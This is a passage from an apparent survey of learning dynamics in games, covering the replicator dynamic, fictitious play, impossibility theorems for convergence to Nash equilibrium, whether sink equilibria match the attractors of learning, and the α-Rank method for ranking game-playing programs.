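rate of change of x(s) = x(s) · (u(s) − ū).

- x(s) is the probability that the player uses s.
- u(s) is the expected payoff of s against the other players' current mixed strategies.
- ū is the player's average payoff, which weights each strategy's payoff by its probability.

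The bracket is positive if s earns more than the player's average, so the probability of s grows, and negative if s earns less, so it shrinks. The factor x(s) makes the change proportional to how much the player already uses s, so a strategy with probability zero stays at zero. For example, if a player uses three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the strategies earn 1, 2 and 0, the average is 1.1 and the probabilities change at rates of −0.05, 0.27 and −0.22. These rates add up to zero, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

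Like fictitious play, the replicator dynamic depends on the total each strategy would have earned so far, but it makes each strategy's probability proportional to e raised to its total. If two strategies start out equally likely, a lead of 1 makes the leader 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a lead of 10 makes it 22,000 times as likely. So when the totals are far apart, as they are late in Shapley's game, the player behaves almost as in fictitious play. *Computing stable limit cycles* proves that, if fictitious play runs in continuous time, a cycle of profiles is stable under one rule exactly when it is stable under the other.

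### Latest moves and long-run averages

In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities with which Row and Column show heads. Under the replicator dynamic, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2, so play that starts elsewhere never reaches it. If Row starts at 0.8 and Column at 0.5, Row's probability swings between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

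The averages of x and y over each lap nevertheless equal their equilibrium values exactly. The equation for Row implies that ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 4y − 2. After a full lap, x is back where it started, so these changes cancel and the average of y must be 1/2. The same argument gives an average of 1/2 for x.

So "learning converges" can mean that the long-run averages settle or that the players' current strategies do. In matching pennies, only the averages settle.

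*Computing stable limit cycles* shows that fictitious play can keep following a cycle of four profiles only if the mixture that balances the cycle is an equilibrium of the whole game, in which case the averages converge to that equilibrium. Such a cycle always involves two players with two strategies each. In the version of matching pennies where sitting out pays Row half a point, the balanced mixture pays Row 0 on average, so it is not an equilibrium. Row's total for sitting out eventually overtakes the totals for heads and tails, and fictitious play leaves the cycle, while best-response switching never leaves it.

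Krishna and Sjöström proved that if two players' fictitious play follows a cycle of more than four strategy pairs, in a game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, the averages do not converge either. In continuous time, every lap of a four-cycle takes the same time, whereas the laps of Shapley's cycle grow geometrically longer.

### Jordan's game and the three networks

Jordan's game, from 1993, has three players in a ring. Each chooses heads or tails and gets 1 if its choice differs from the next player's, and 0 otherwise. This is the three-network routing example with different labels, because each network there also does better by differing from the next. As in the routing rings, an odd number of players rules out a pure equilibrium. The state graph is also the same, with eight profiles, six of which form a cycle.

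With the earlier route payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the networks also gain the same amount from each switch as Jordan's players do. Both learning rules depend only on these payoff differences, so the networks would learn in the same way as Jordan's players.

Under fictitious play, the run lengths here are Fibonacci numbers, ignoring rounding: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. After a player switches, its new choice builds a lead for two runs, until its neighbour switches too. The lead then shrinks at the same speed, so the next run lasts as long as the previous two combined. Each run ends up about 1.6 times as long as the one before, so the averages never settle.

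Under the replicator dynamic, the only equilibrium, where everyone mixes evenly, is unstable. A small deviation in which all three players move equally in the same direction shrinks at rate 1/2. But Hart and Mas-Colell's argument from the first section shows that the growth rates in all directions must add up to zero, so deviations in the other two directions grow at rate 1/4 each. Play spirals out towards the cycle of six profiles.

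### A cycle that pays better than the equilibrium

In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied a lopsided version of this game. A player who matches its neighbour gets 0, one who plays heads against tails gets 1, and one who plays tails against heads gets M, where M is at least 1.

In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and the three payoffs add up to 3M/(M + 1), which is less than 3. At every profile of the six-profile cycle, one player gets M, one gets 1 and one gets 0, so the total is M + 1, the highest possible. With M = 9, the total is 2.7 in equilibrium and 10 in the cycle. The equilibrium total is so low because, at M = 9, all three players show tails at once 73 per cent of the time, and then nobody gets anything.

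For best-response play, the cycle is the only sink, so the price of sinking is 1. To find out whether this good result depended on players being short-sighted, Kleinberg and colleagues studied the replicator dynamic, under which no player has regret in the long run. They proved that for M of at least 7, play converges to the six-profile cycle and the total payoff approaches M + 1. This holds from every start where all three players mix, unless all three use the same probability. In that case, their probabilities stay equal and play approaches the equilibrium.

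The proof uses two measures of progress:

1. While the total payoff is no higher than at the equilibrium, it keeps rising, so play leaves this region and never returns.
2. Above that level, let P be the product of xᴹ(1 − x) over the three players, where x is a player's probability of heads. P changes at the rate (M + 1) · P · (equilibrium total − current total), which is negative. P therefore falls to zero, which means that play approaches profiles where at least one player uses a pure strategy.

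A longer argument then shows that the players' probabilities keep crossing their equilibrium values in a fixed order, and that each repetition brings play closer to the six-profile cycle.

The result carries over to routing. If the favourite route is worth M + 1, the direct route 1 and a route that has vanished 0, the networks gain as much from each switch as the players in this game. With a favourite route worth 10, the equilibrium total is 3, while the cycle gives a total of 11 or 12 if switching carries no penalty. Whether a group loses by failing to settle depends on the game. In the ten-player game of Goemans and colleagues, endless switching was far worse than any equilibrium.

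The total payoff is high, but each player's average payoff keeps rising and falling, because the player who gets M keeps changing and each turn lasts longer than the one before.

Abbadi and colleagues show that Jordan's cycle attracts nearby play under a broad family of no-regret rules, beyond the replicator dynamic alone. Under these rules, players choose the mixture with the highest total payoff so far, minus a penalty that keeps them from concentrating too quickly on one strategy.

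### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

The 2003 theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell, introduced in the first section, covers a large class of other learning rules, including rules under which players do not try to raise their payoffs. The rules must be uncoupled, smooth and deterministic, with no memory of earlier play. No such rule converges to equilibrium in every game of a family that includes Jordan's game and all its slight variations. Convergence here also requires that play return to the equilibrium after any small deviation, at a rate that does not vanish near it.

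The theorem still allows rules of this kind to succeed in narrower families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal its opponent's. It allows other rules that stay close to equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly leave it. Players can also learn to reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and no player gains by deviating. In the game of Kleinberg and colleagues, one such signal assigns heads to a randomly chosen player and tails to the other two, which achieves the highest total payoff, M + 1.

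Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who can randomize and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. For example, each player could repeat its move if the last two rounds were identical and its move was a best response, and otherwise pick a move at random. Once the players play the same equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes again. Remembering one round is not enough, because a player who is already playing a best response can't tell whether the others have stopped changing their moves.

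This is closer to blind search than to learning. If 20 players have two strategies each and the game has a single equilibrium, the chance that two consecutive random rounds both land on it is about one in a trillion.

### Rules that may use all the payoffs

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* is the preprint of a theorem that Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove published in 2023. It covers rules that may use everyone's payoffs, as long as they are continuous, deterministic and memoryless. The proof needs only one game:

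| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **b** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **c** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

This game has six pure equilibria: (a, x), (c, x), (c, y), (b, y), (b, z) and (a, z). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's strategy. That player is indifferent between the two strategies, so any mixture of them is also an equilibrium, and the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

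No rule can steadily draw every starting point onto the whole loop. That would in effect deform the space of all mixed profiles, which has no hole, into a loop, which has one, and this is impossible. Similarly, a continuous flow that pushes the points of a disc out to the rim must leave at least one point behind, such as the centre. So some starting points never reach the loop, or play that comes near the loop can move away again.

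A profile is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. In the theorem, a learning rule converges only if its chain recurrent profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. No rule meets this condition in the game above.

A second theorem replaces equilibria with approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. In some games, no rule has exactly these as its chain recurrent profiles, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This holds for the game above and a range of games around it. The requirement is strict enough that even a rule that always ended at an exact equilibrium would fail it, because play would not stay at the other approximate equilibria.

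### Rules that are quick to compute

The first section mentioned the two weak points that Biggar and colleagues found in the 2023 proof: its strong definition of convergence and its reliance on ties in the payoffs, without which the loop would not exist. They separate three versions of convergence:

- **Basic:** from every starting point, play tends to some equilibrium.
- **Uniform:** in addition, some measure of the remaining distance falls at every profile that is not an equilibrium.
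- **Global:** in addition, the measure has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

The 2023 theorem rules out only the global version. A rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium satisfies the other two versions in every game, with the distance to that equilibrium as the measure. It fails the global version on the loop because the other equilibria are at different distances from the chosen one.

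Since the players would first have to find that equilibrium, Biggar and colleagues ask which convergent rules players could compute efficiently at each step, and give three partial answers:

- **Heading straight for one equilibrium.** An efficient version would imply P = PPAD. A program could ask for the rule's direction at a single profile, and an equilibrium would lie somewhere on that line. Biggar and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time.
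- **Dividing the space among several equilibria.** They also construct a rule in which each equilibrium has its own region. An efficient version would imply that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. If a game has one equilibrium, the rule heads straight for it, but if it has several, the direction at a random profile almost never points exactly at one. The rule would therefore reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard to decide.
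- **Any rule with an efficient measure of progress.** If players could compute both the rule and a measure that improves at every step, finding an equilibrium would become a search for a point that no step can improve. Every problem in PPAD would then also be in PLS, which most researchers doubt.

These results do not exclude an efficient rule whose progress is hard to measure. The conjecture of Biggar and colleagues would exclude it unless P = PPAD, but they explain why a proof may be difficult. The natural approach is to query a supposed rule at a moderate number of profiles and compute an equilibrium from its answers. They show that the answers may contain no useful information. An adversary can answer with tiny steps of a well-known rule, which the questioner could have computed alone, and afterwards describe a different rule that gives the same answers and still converges to an equilibrium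 from every starting point.

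## Whether sink equilibria predict where learning ends

No known practical learning rule is certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, so equilibrium may be the wrong prediction. In 2018, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed that the outcome of a game is wherever its dynamics lead, and that sink equilibria are a usable approximation of that outcome. Most work testing the idea uses the replicator dynamic, under which a strategy becomes more likely when it earns more than the player's average payoff.

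### Outcomes defined by dynamics

Papadimitriou and Piliouras compare Coordination with matching pennies. Under the replicator dynamic, both games have the same five resting points, the four pure profiles and the even mixture. In Coordination almost every other starting point leads to one of the two pure equilibria, but in matching pennies play circles the even mixture forever. They count a mixed profile as an outcome if play keeps returning to it, even after small disturbances. By this definition, Coordination has two outcomes, while in matching pennies every mixed profile is an outcome.

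In larger games play can be chaotic, which makes it hard to say where it returns. Charles Conley's work of the 1970s gets around this by using the chain recurrent profiles of the previous section, to which play can return with arbitrarily small nudges. Conley proved that all play approaches such profiles.

Chain recurrent profiles form groups whose members can reach one another by nudged play, much like strongly connected components. With constant slight noise, play eventually leaves every group that has an exit, so the groups without exits are natural candidates for the outcome. But these groups can be very complicated. Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested using the sinks of the preference graph instead, because every game has them and they are easy to find when the payoffs are written out.

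One objection is that players who can predict one another's behaviour have reason to behave differently. Papadimitriou and Piliouras reply that this change in behaviour is itself a new dynamic, which ideally also ends in a sink. They conjectured this for a broad class of dynamics but did not prove it.

### The span of a sink

A sink is a set of pure profiles, but learning players use mixed strategies. To compare sinks with the outcomes of learning, we use the span of a sink, also called its content. The span is the set of mixed profiles that give positive probability only to pure profiles in the sink.

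In the three-network example, each network has some probability of going direct, so the mixed profiles form a cube with the eight pure profiles at its corners. The span of the sink consists of six corners and the six edges that join them in a cycle. At every other point of the cube, play has some chance of being at DDD or VVV, which are outside the sink. In matching pennies, the span is the whole square of mixed profiles. The span of a pure equilibrium is the equilibrium itself.

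An attractor is a minimal set of mixed profiles that draws in all play starting nearby. If sink equilibria predict outcomes well, their spans should match the attractors.

### Every attractor contains a sink

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved half of this match. Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink, together with its whole span. The proof relies on two properties of the dynamic:

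- A strategy with probability zero stays at zero. If players start with only some of their strategies, they therefore play a smaller game, which the missing strategies do not affect.
- While all strategies have positive probability, the flow of play preserves volume, after a suitable change of variables. An attractor would have to shrink the region around it, so it cannot lie entirely among such profiles.

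An attractor must therefore include profiles in which some player has dropped a strategy. Repeating the argument on the smaller game that remains eventually shows that the attractor contains a pure profile. Between two pure profiles that differ only in one player's strategy, play moves towards the one that player prefers. So the attractor also contains everything that improving switches can reach from its pure profile, including a sink equilibrium.

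The result for the span follows by again building up from the edges. If an attractor contained the whole boundary of a smaller game but not its interior, some set in the interior would repel all the play around it, which volume preservation also rules out.

A game therefore has finitely many attractors, at most one for each sink. If its preference graph is strongly connected, the only attractor is the set of all mixed profiles.

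Biggar and Shames then stated two conjectures:

- **Weak:** every attractor contains exactly one sink, and every sink lies in an attractor.
- **Strong:** the attractors are exactly the spans of the sinks.

Under the strong conjecture, the attractors would depend only on how players rank their options, not on the sizes of the payoffs. Both conjectures hold when every sink is a subgame, meaning that it consists of all combinations of some set of strategies for each player. This covers games whose sinks are all pure equilibria, including potential games and weakly acyclic games without ties. It also covers two-player games without ties in which one player has only two strategies. Two-player zero-sum games have a single sink, and *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that its span is the attractor.

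### How play escapes from a sink

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, refuted both conjectures. Their counterexamples depend on a local source, a profile in the sink from which play can escape through mixed strategies. The following game has one:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
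| **c** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No improving switch leads to (b, y), because b is Row's worst reply to y and y is Column's worst reply to b. The other eight profiles can all reach one another, so they form the only sink.

Suppose that play is near (a, x), and that the players are not using c or z. Row can gain 1 by switching to b, and Column can gain 1 by switching to y. If players moved one at a time, only one of them would switch, because after that the other would prefer to stay. But learning players shift their probabilities together. Let w be the probability that Row plays b, and suppose that Column plays y with the same probability. Then

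rate of change of w = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w).

This is positive until w reaches 1/2. If w starts at 0.01, the probability of (b, y) rises from 0.0001 towards 1/4, although no improving switch leads to that profile. Play can start as close to (a, x) as we like and still get this far from the span of the sink, so the span is not an attractor.

More generally, the replicator dynamic changes the probability of any pure profile s as follows:

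rate of change of P(s) = P(s) × (sum over players of the gain from switching alone to the player's part in s).

Near (a, x), the two gains for (b, y) add up to 2, so its probability grows. The preference graph has arcs only for switches by one player, so it does not show this joint drift.

A local source may also be a mixed profile. It is any profile in the span of the sink that lies in some smaller game not wholly inside the span, where any player who switches to an unused strategy of that smaller game gains. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the span of a sink with a local source is never an attractor.

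### Two sinks in one attractor

Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted the weak conjecture with a three-player game that has two sinks but only one attractor, which contains both. Attractors somewhat larger than spans would not have been enough to refute it.

The important part of the game has three players who each choose 0 or 1. Everybody gets a payoff of 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any player gains by switching to 1, but then nobody can gain by switching again, so no path of improving switches leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The full game adds strategies that put these two profiles in different sinks.

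Now suppose that all three players choose 1 with the same probability w. Under the replicator dynamic,

rate of change of w = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so play that starts near (0, 0, 0) rises towards w = 1/2 and stops there. Any upward push from that point, however small, sends it on to (1, 1, 1). An attractor must contain everything that play starting arbitrarily close to it can reach, so an attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must also contain (1, 1, 1).

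This route requires a coincidence in the starting probabilities. If one player starts with a higher probability of choosing 1 than the other two, that player's probability passes 1/2 first. The other two probabilities then drop back to 0, and play ends at a profile with a single 1, which is still in the first sink. So the example shows that sinks do not correspond to attractors, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary play to cross from one sink to another.

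The same construction doesn't work with two players, because in a two-player game improving switches can always lead to a pure equilibrium from a profile that both players want to leave. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead build a chain of several mixed profiles, where play can move from each profile to the next and finally into a different sink. Whether play can make each step depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

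### A test for two-player games

Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition, called pseudoconvexity, under which the span of a sink in a two-player game is always an attractor. The condition concerns groups of four profiles, formed by two strategies for each player, with exactly three of the four in the sink. In each group, one profile is diagonally opposite the one missing from the sink. The sink is pseudoconvex if the players' gains from switching into that opposite profile from its two neighbours always add up to at least zero, counting a loss as negative. A program can check every such group in polynomial time.

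The sink in the three-by-three game above fails the test. The profile opposite (b, y) is (a, x), and Row and Column each lose 1 by switching into it, for a total of −2.

Shapley's game passes this test. In its rock, paper, scissors version, the sink is the cycle of the six profiles that are not draws. One of these is (rock, paper), where Row plays rock and Column plays paper. Column gains 1 by switching into it from scissors, and Row loses 1 by switching into it from scissors, for a total of zero. The same holds at the other five profiles.

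The proof tracks the total probability of the profiles in the sink, which is 1 on the span and less than 1 everywhere else. Near the span, only groups of four that fail the test could make this total fall. If no group fails, the total keeps rising towards 1.

Zero-sum games and sinks that are subgames also pass. But the test is sufficient, not necessary. A sink that is a single cycle of six profiles passes only if every switch gains the same amount, because each gain must be at least as large as the next and the gains cannot keep falling around a cycle.

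### Sinks that are a single cycle

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, from February 2026, removes this restriction. It proves that if a sink is a single cycle, its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, for any number of players and any payoffs with the same preference graph. For a cycle of four profiles, the span is the whole square of mixed profiles bounded by the cycle. For longer cycles, the span is the cycle itself.

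The three-network example is such a sink, so play that starts near its cycle converges to it no matter how much each network values its favourite route. Kleinberg and colleagues had needed a long argument to prove convergence for one family of payoffs in this game.

The proof first considers fictitious play in continuous time. A sink that is a single cycle has only one arc out of each profile, so play on the cycle must follow it. The proof must still establish whether nearby play approaches a single pattern. As in Shapley's game, the length of each run depends on how far ahead the leading strategy is and how fast that lead shrinks. Over a full lap, each payoff gain appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so the gains cancel. In a cycle longer than four, leads left over from earlier runs make the laps grow longer. Play has then gone on long enough for the replicator dynamic to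 behave almost like fictitious play.

The same work gives a test for any proposed cycle, including one that play could leave by another improving switch:

1. List the total payoff that each strategy would have earned so far.
2. For each switch in the cycle, write down the matrix that turns the totals at the start of a run into the totals at its end. This is possible because totals grow at constant rates during a run.
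3. Multiply these matrices together to get the effect of one lap.
4. Find the largest eigenvalue of the product, which is the factor by which the totals eventually grow in each lap. The cycle is stable if this eigenvalue is a real number above 1, no other eigenvalue is as large, and the matching pattern of totals makes play follow the cycle with a positive time at each profile.

In the three-network example with the earlier payoffs, each run is about 1.618 times as long as the one before, so the eigenvalue for a lap of six runs is about 18. In Shapley's game, the eigenvalue is about 273.

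This test runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle. It checks whether a given cycle is stable, but nobody knows whether there is an efficient way to find a stable cycle or to tell if a game has one. Most stable cycles are not attractors. Play near such a cycle may converge to it if everybody uses every strategy, but play that starts without some of the strategies moves away.

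### What preferences cannot decide

In August 2026, Abbadi and colleagues asked how far preferences alone determine where learning ends under the wider family of no-regret rules described in the previous section, which includes the replicator dynamic. If a set of mixed profiles is stable under one of these rules, no strictly improving switch leads out of the pure profiles in the set. In a game without ties, the span of a subgame is stable and draws in nearby play exactly when no improving switch leaves the subgame, so preferences alone settle this case.

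So in weakly acyclic games without ties, the attractors under the smooth rules in the family are the pure equilibria. Johnston and colleagues showed that nearly all random games with many players, few strategies and at least one pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic. Abbadi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why such learning rules often work well in games with many players.

For other sets, preferences can be insufficient. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with two strategies each, in which seven of the eight profiles form the only sink. In the cube of mixed profiles, the span of this sink is the three faces that do not touch the missing corner. Suppose the third player chooses between the top and bottom of the cube, and play is near the centre of the top face. The third player then gains on average by moving down, and does so before the other two have moved towards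 another face of the span. The preference graph shows that moving down is a loss above the missing corner, but not whether gains at other corners outweigh that loss.

This instability occurs under every rule in the family, even when all players start by mixing both strategies. None of the sink's pure profiles is a local source, but the centre of the top face is a mixed local source. Biggar and Papadimitriou had asked whether every sink whose span isn't an attractor contains a local source. The example is consistent with the answer being yes, but the question remains open.

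### A condition that uses payoffs

Abbadi and colleagues therefore proposed a condition that works for any number of players. For each pair of a profile in the set and a profile outside it, they add up what each player would gain by switching alone from its strategy in the first to its strategy in the second. If no total is above zero, the set is "resilient to aggregate deviations". Under the replicator dynamic, the span of a resilient set is an attractor if no player can leave the set by a switch that raises its payoff or keeps it the same.

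The same sum determines how the probability of a profile changes, so resilience keeps the probabilities of outside profiles from growing while play is close to the set. In the three-network example, with routes worth 2, 1 and 0, the outside profiles are DDD and VVV. The table gives the totals for two profiles in the cycle, and the totals for the other four follow by symmetry.

| From | Towards | Gains | Total |
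|---|---|---|---|
| VDD | DDD | network 1: −1 | −1 |
| VDD | VVV | network 2: −1, network 3: +1 | 0 |
| VVD | DDD | network 1: −1, network 2: +1 | 0 |
| VVD | VVV | network 3: −1 | −1 |

No total is positive, so the cycle is an attractor. If the favourite route is worth 10 instead of 2, network 3 gains 9 in the second row and the total becomes 8. The set is then no longer resilient, but it is still an attractor by the theorem about single cycles. The resilience result covers many sets that are not cycles, so neither result implies the other.

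Checking a given set for resilience, or searching for a resilient one, takes time at most proportional to the number of players times the square of the number of profiles. Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a subgame that is an attractor but not resilient. No known condition identifies every attractor from payoffs at pure profiles.

### Attractors that are larger than where play goes

An attractor has to draw in all nearby play at a uniform rate, including play that starts with almost no probability on some strategies. It can therefore cover much more than what players would usually do, which makes it a vague prediction.

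In the version of matching pennies where Row can sit out and lose half a point, all six profiles form one sink, so the only attractor is the set of all mixed profiles. But sitting out is worse for Row than tossing its coin, which earns 0 on average whatever Column does. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of the probability of sitting out to the geometric mean of the probabilities of heads and tails shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2). So if Row starts with some probability of each strategy, sitting out disappears and only ordinary matching pennies remains. The attractor includes sitting out because it can first become very likely if Row starts with almost no chance of playing the better side of the coin.

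Biggar and Papadimitriou give a similar example and suggest that weaker notions of convergence might give sharper predictions. Abbadi and colleagues present four games that have the same preference graph and differ in only one payoff. None has an attractor smaller than the whole set of mixed profiles, but play converges to different parts of it.

### Which sink play ends in

When a game has several sinks, a prediction must also include how likely play is to end in each. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed treating a game as a function that turns probabilities for where play starts into probabilities for where it ends.

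They also added noise to the learning rule. Players' probabilities follow a step-by-step version of the replicator dynamic with small random disturbances, and at a pure profile a randomly chosen player occasionally tries another strategy. They state that this process almost certainly ends in a sink. Noise therefore makes sinks relevant even in games where their spans are not attractors.

For players who start at pure profiles, Hakim and colleagues calculate the probability of each sink exactly, using the method described in the section on sink equilibria. For mixed starting points they rely on simulation. At each step of their noisy replicator:

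1. The mixed profile moves slightly towards the players' best responses.
2. A small random disturbance, drawn from a normal distribution, is added to it.
3. If the result is not a valid mixed profile, it moves to the nearest one that is.

A strategy whose probability reaches zero is never played again, so players tend to drop strategies until play is close to a pure profile. Near a pure profile, the process behaves like a random walk on the preference graph, where the probability of each switch is proportional to the switching player's gain.

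Hakim and colleagues drew starting points at random, usually uniformly from all mixed profiles. In the example they show, they ran the process 40 times from each one. On a laptop, they tested games with random payoffs, 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 strategies per player. They cannot have tested 12 players with 12 strategies each, because that game has almost nine trillion profiles.

They stopped when the estimated distribution was within 1 per cent of the final one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This measures how far the estimate had settled but does not compare it with a known correct answer, so it would not reveal an error caused by the step size or the noise level. Hakim and colleagues list the effect of these two settings as an open problem.

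### α-Rank

The most direct application of sinks is *α-Rank*, a method for ranking game-playing programs. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) developed it largely at the AI company DeepMind and tested it on versions of the Go program AlphaGo, AlphaZero, simulated soccer players and poker programs.

Ranking such programs is difficult because A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. α-Rank treats the choice of program as a game in itself. Each strategy is a program, or agent, and the payoffs are the agents' average results against one another. It then imagines a population for each player, with m members who all use the same agent:

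1. One member of one population switches to a different agent, chosen at random.
2. The members of that population copy one another, and are more likely to copy those who do better.
3. Before anyone else switches, the new agent has either taken over the population or died out.

If the new agent earns Δ more than the old one, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ = 0. The number α determines how strongly success affects copying. These probabilities define a random walk on profiles of agents. Every agent has some chance of taking over, so the walk has a single set of long-run proportions. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it.

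When α is large, a better agent almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. The walk then follows the arcs of the preference graph and spends nearly all its time in sinks. Agents outside the sinks get scores close to zero. If there are several sinks, the rare takeovers by worse agents determine how much time the walk spends in each.

### An example with three agents

When two copies of the same population play each other, one population is enough to model the game, and its state is the agent that everyone is using. Biggar and Shames note that if one side's win is the other's loss, the game's preference graph can be drawn with one node per agent. For rock, paper, scissors, the graph is a cycle of three nodes.

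Suppose that three agents, called Rock, Paper and Scissors, beat each other in this way but by different margins. Rock beats Scissors in 90 per cent of games, Scissors beats Paper in 90 per cent, and Paper beats Rock in only 52 per cent. For Paper against Rock, Δ is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, and for the other two pairs it is 0.8. With m = 50, the scores are:

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
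| 10 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

With α = 10, Paper takes over from Rock only a third of the time, so the population stays with Rock about three times as long as with either of the others. With α = 100, an agent with even a narrow advantage almost always takes over, and all three agents score about the same. A fourth agent that loses badly to all three would score close to zero in either case.

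### Weaknesses of α-Rank

The example shows that the ranking can depend on α. Larger values bring the scores closer to the sinks, but they also hide how large an agent's advantage is. With α = 100 in the example, Scissors would take over from Rock with a probability of about 10^(−1702), which an ordinary computer rounds to zero. In a game with two sinks, such rounding can cut the only routes between them, so the scores are no longer unique. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) reports that, in practice, users look for the largest α at which the walk is still connected.

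Errors in the payoffs can matter even more. Suppose Rock actually beats Paper in 51 per cent of games. Rock then beats both of the others, and its score rises to nearly 100 per cent. Telling a 52 per cent win rate from an even one by two standard errors takes about 2,500 games. *α-Rank-Collections* deals with uncertain payoffs of this kind.

The method's running time also grows with the number of profiles, which limits the size of the games it can handle. A game in which eight players each choose among ten agents has 100 million profiles.

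The theory behind α-Rank is weaker than its designers hoped. Omidshafiei and colleagues justified using sinks by their connection to the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamic. In 2022, Biggar and Shames wrote that a one-to-one match between sinks and attractors would greatly strengthen this justification, but the counterexamples have since ruled out such a match in general. The scores still correctly describe the population process that defines them. But if the sink has a local source, learners who follow the replicator dynamic could regularly play agents with scores near zero. In the three-by-three game above, for example, the combination (b, y) would score almost zero.

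*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to dynamic games, in which the situation changes as the players act, and ranks combinations of the players' policies for the whole game. Researchers can now check whether the sinks a ranking is based on are also attractors, using the pseudoconvexity test for two-player games and the condition of Abbadi and colleagues for games with more players. A set that fails either test may still be an attractor.
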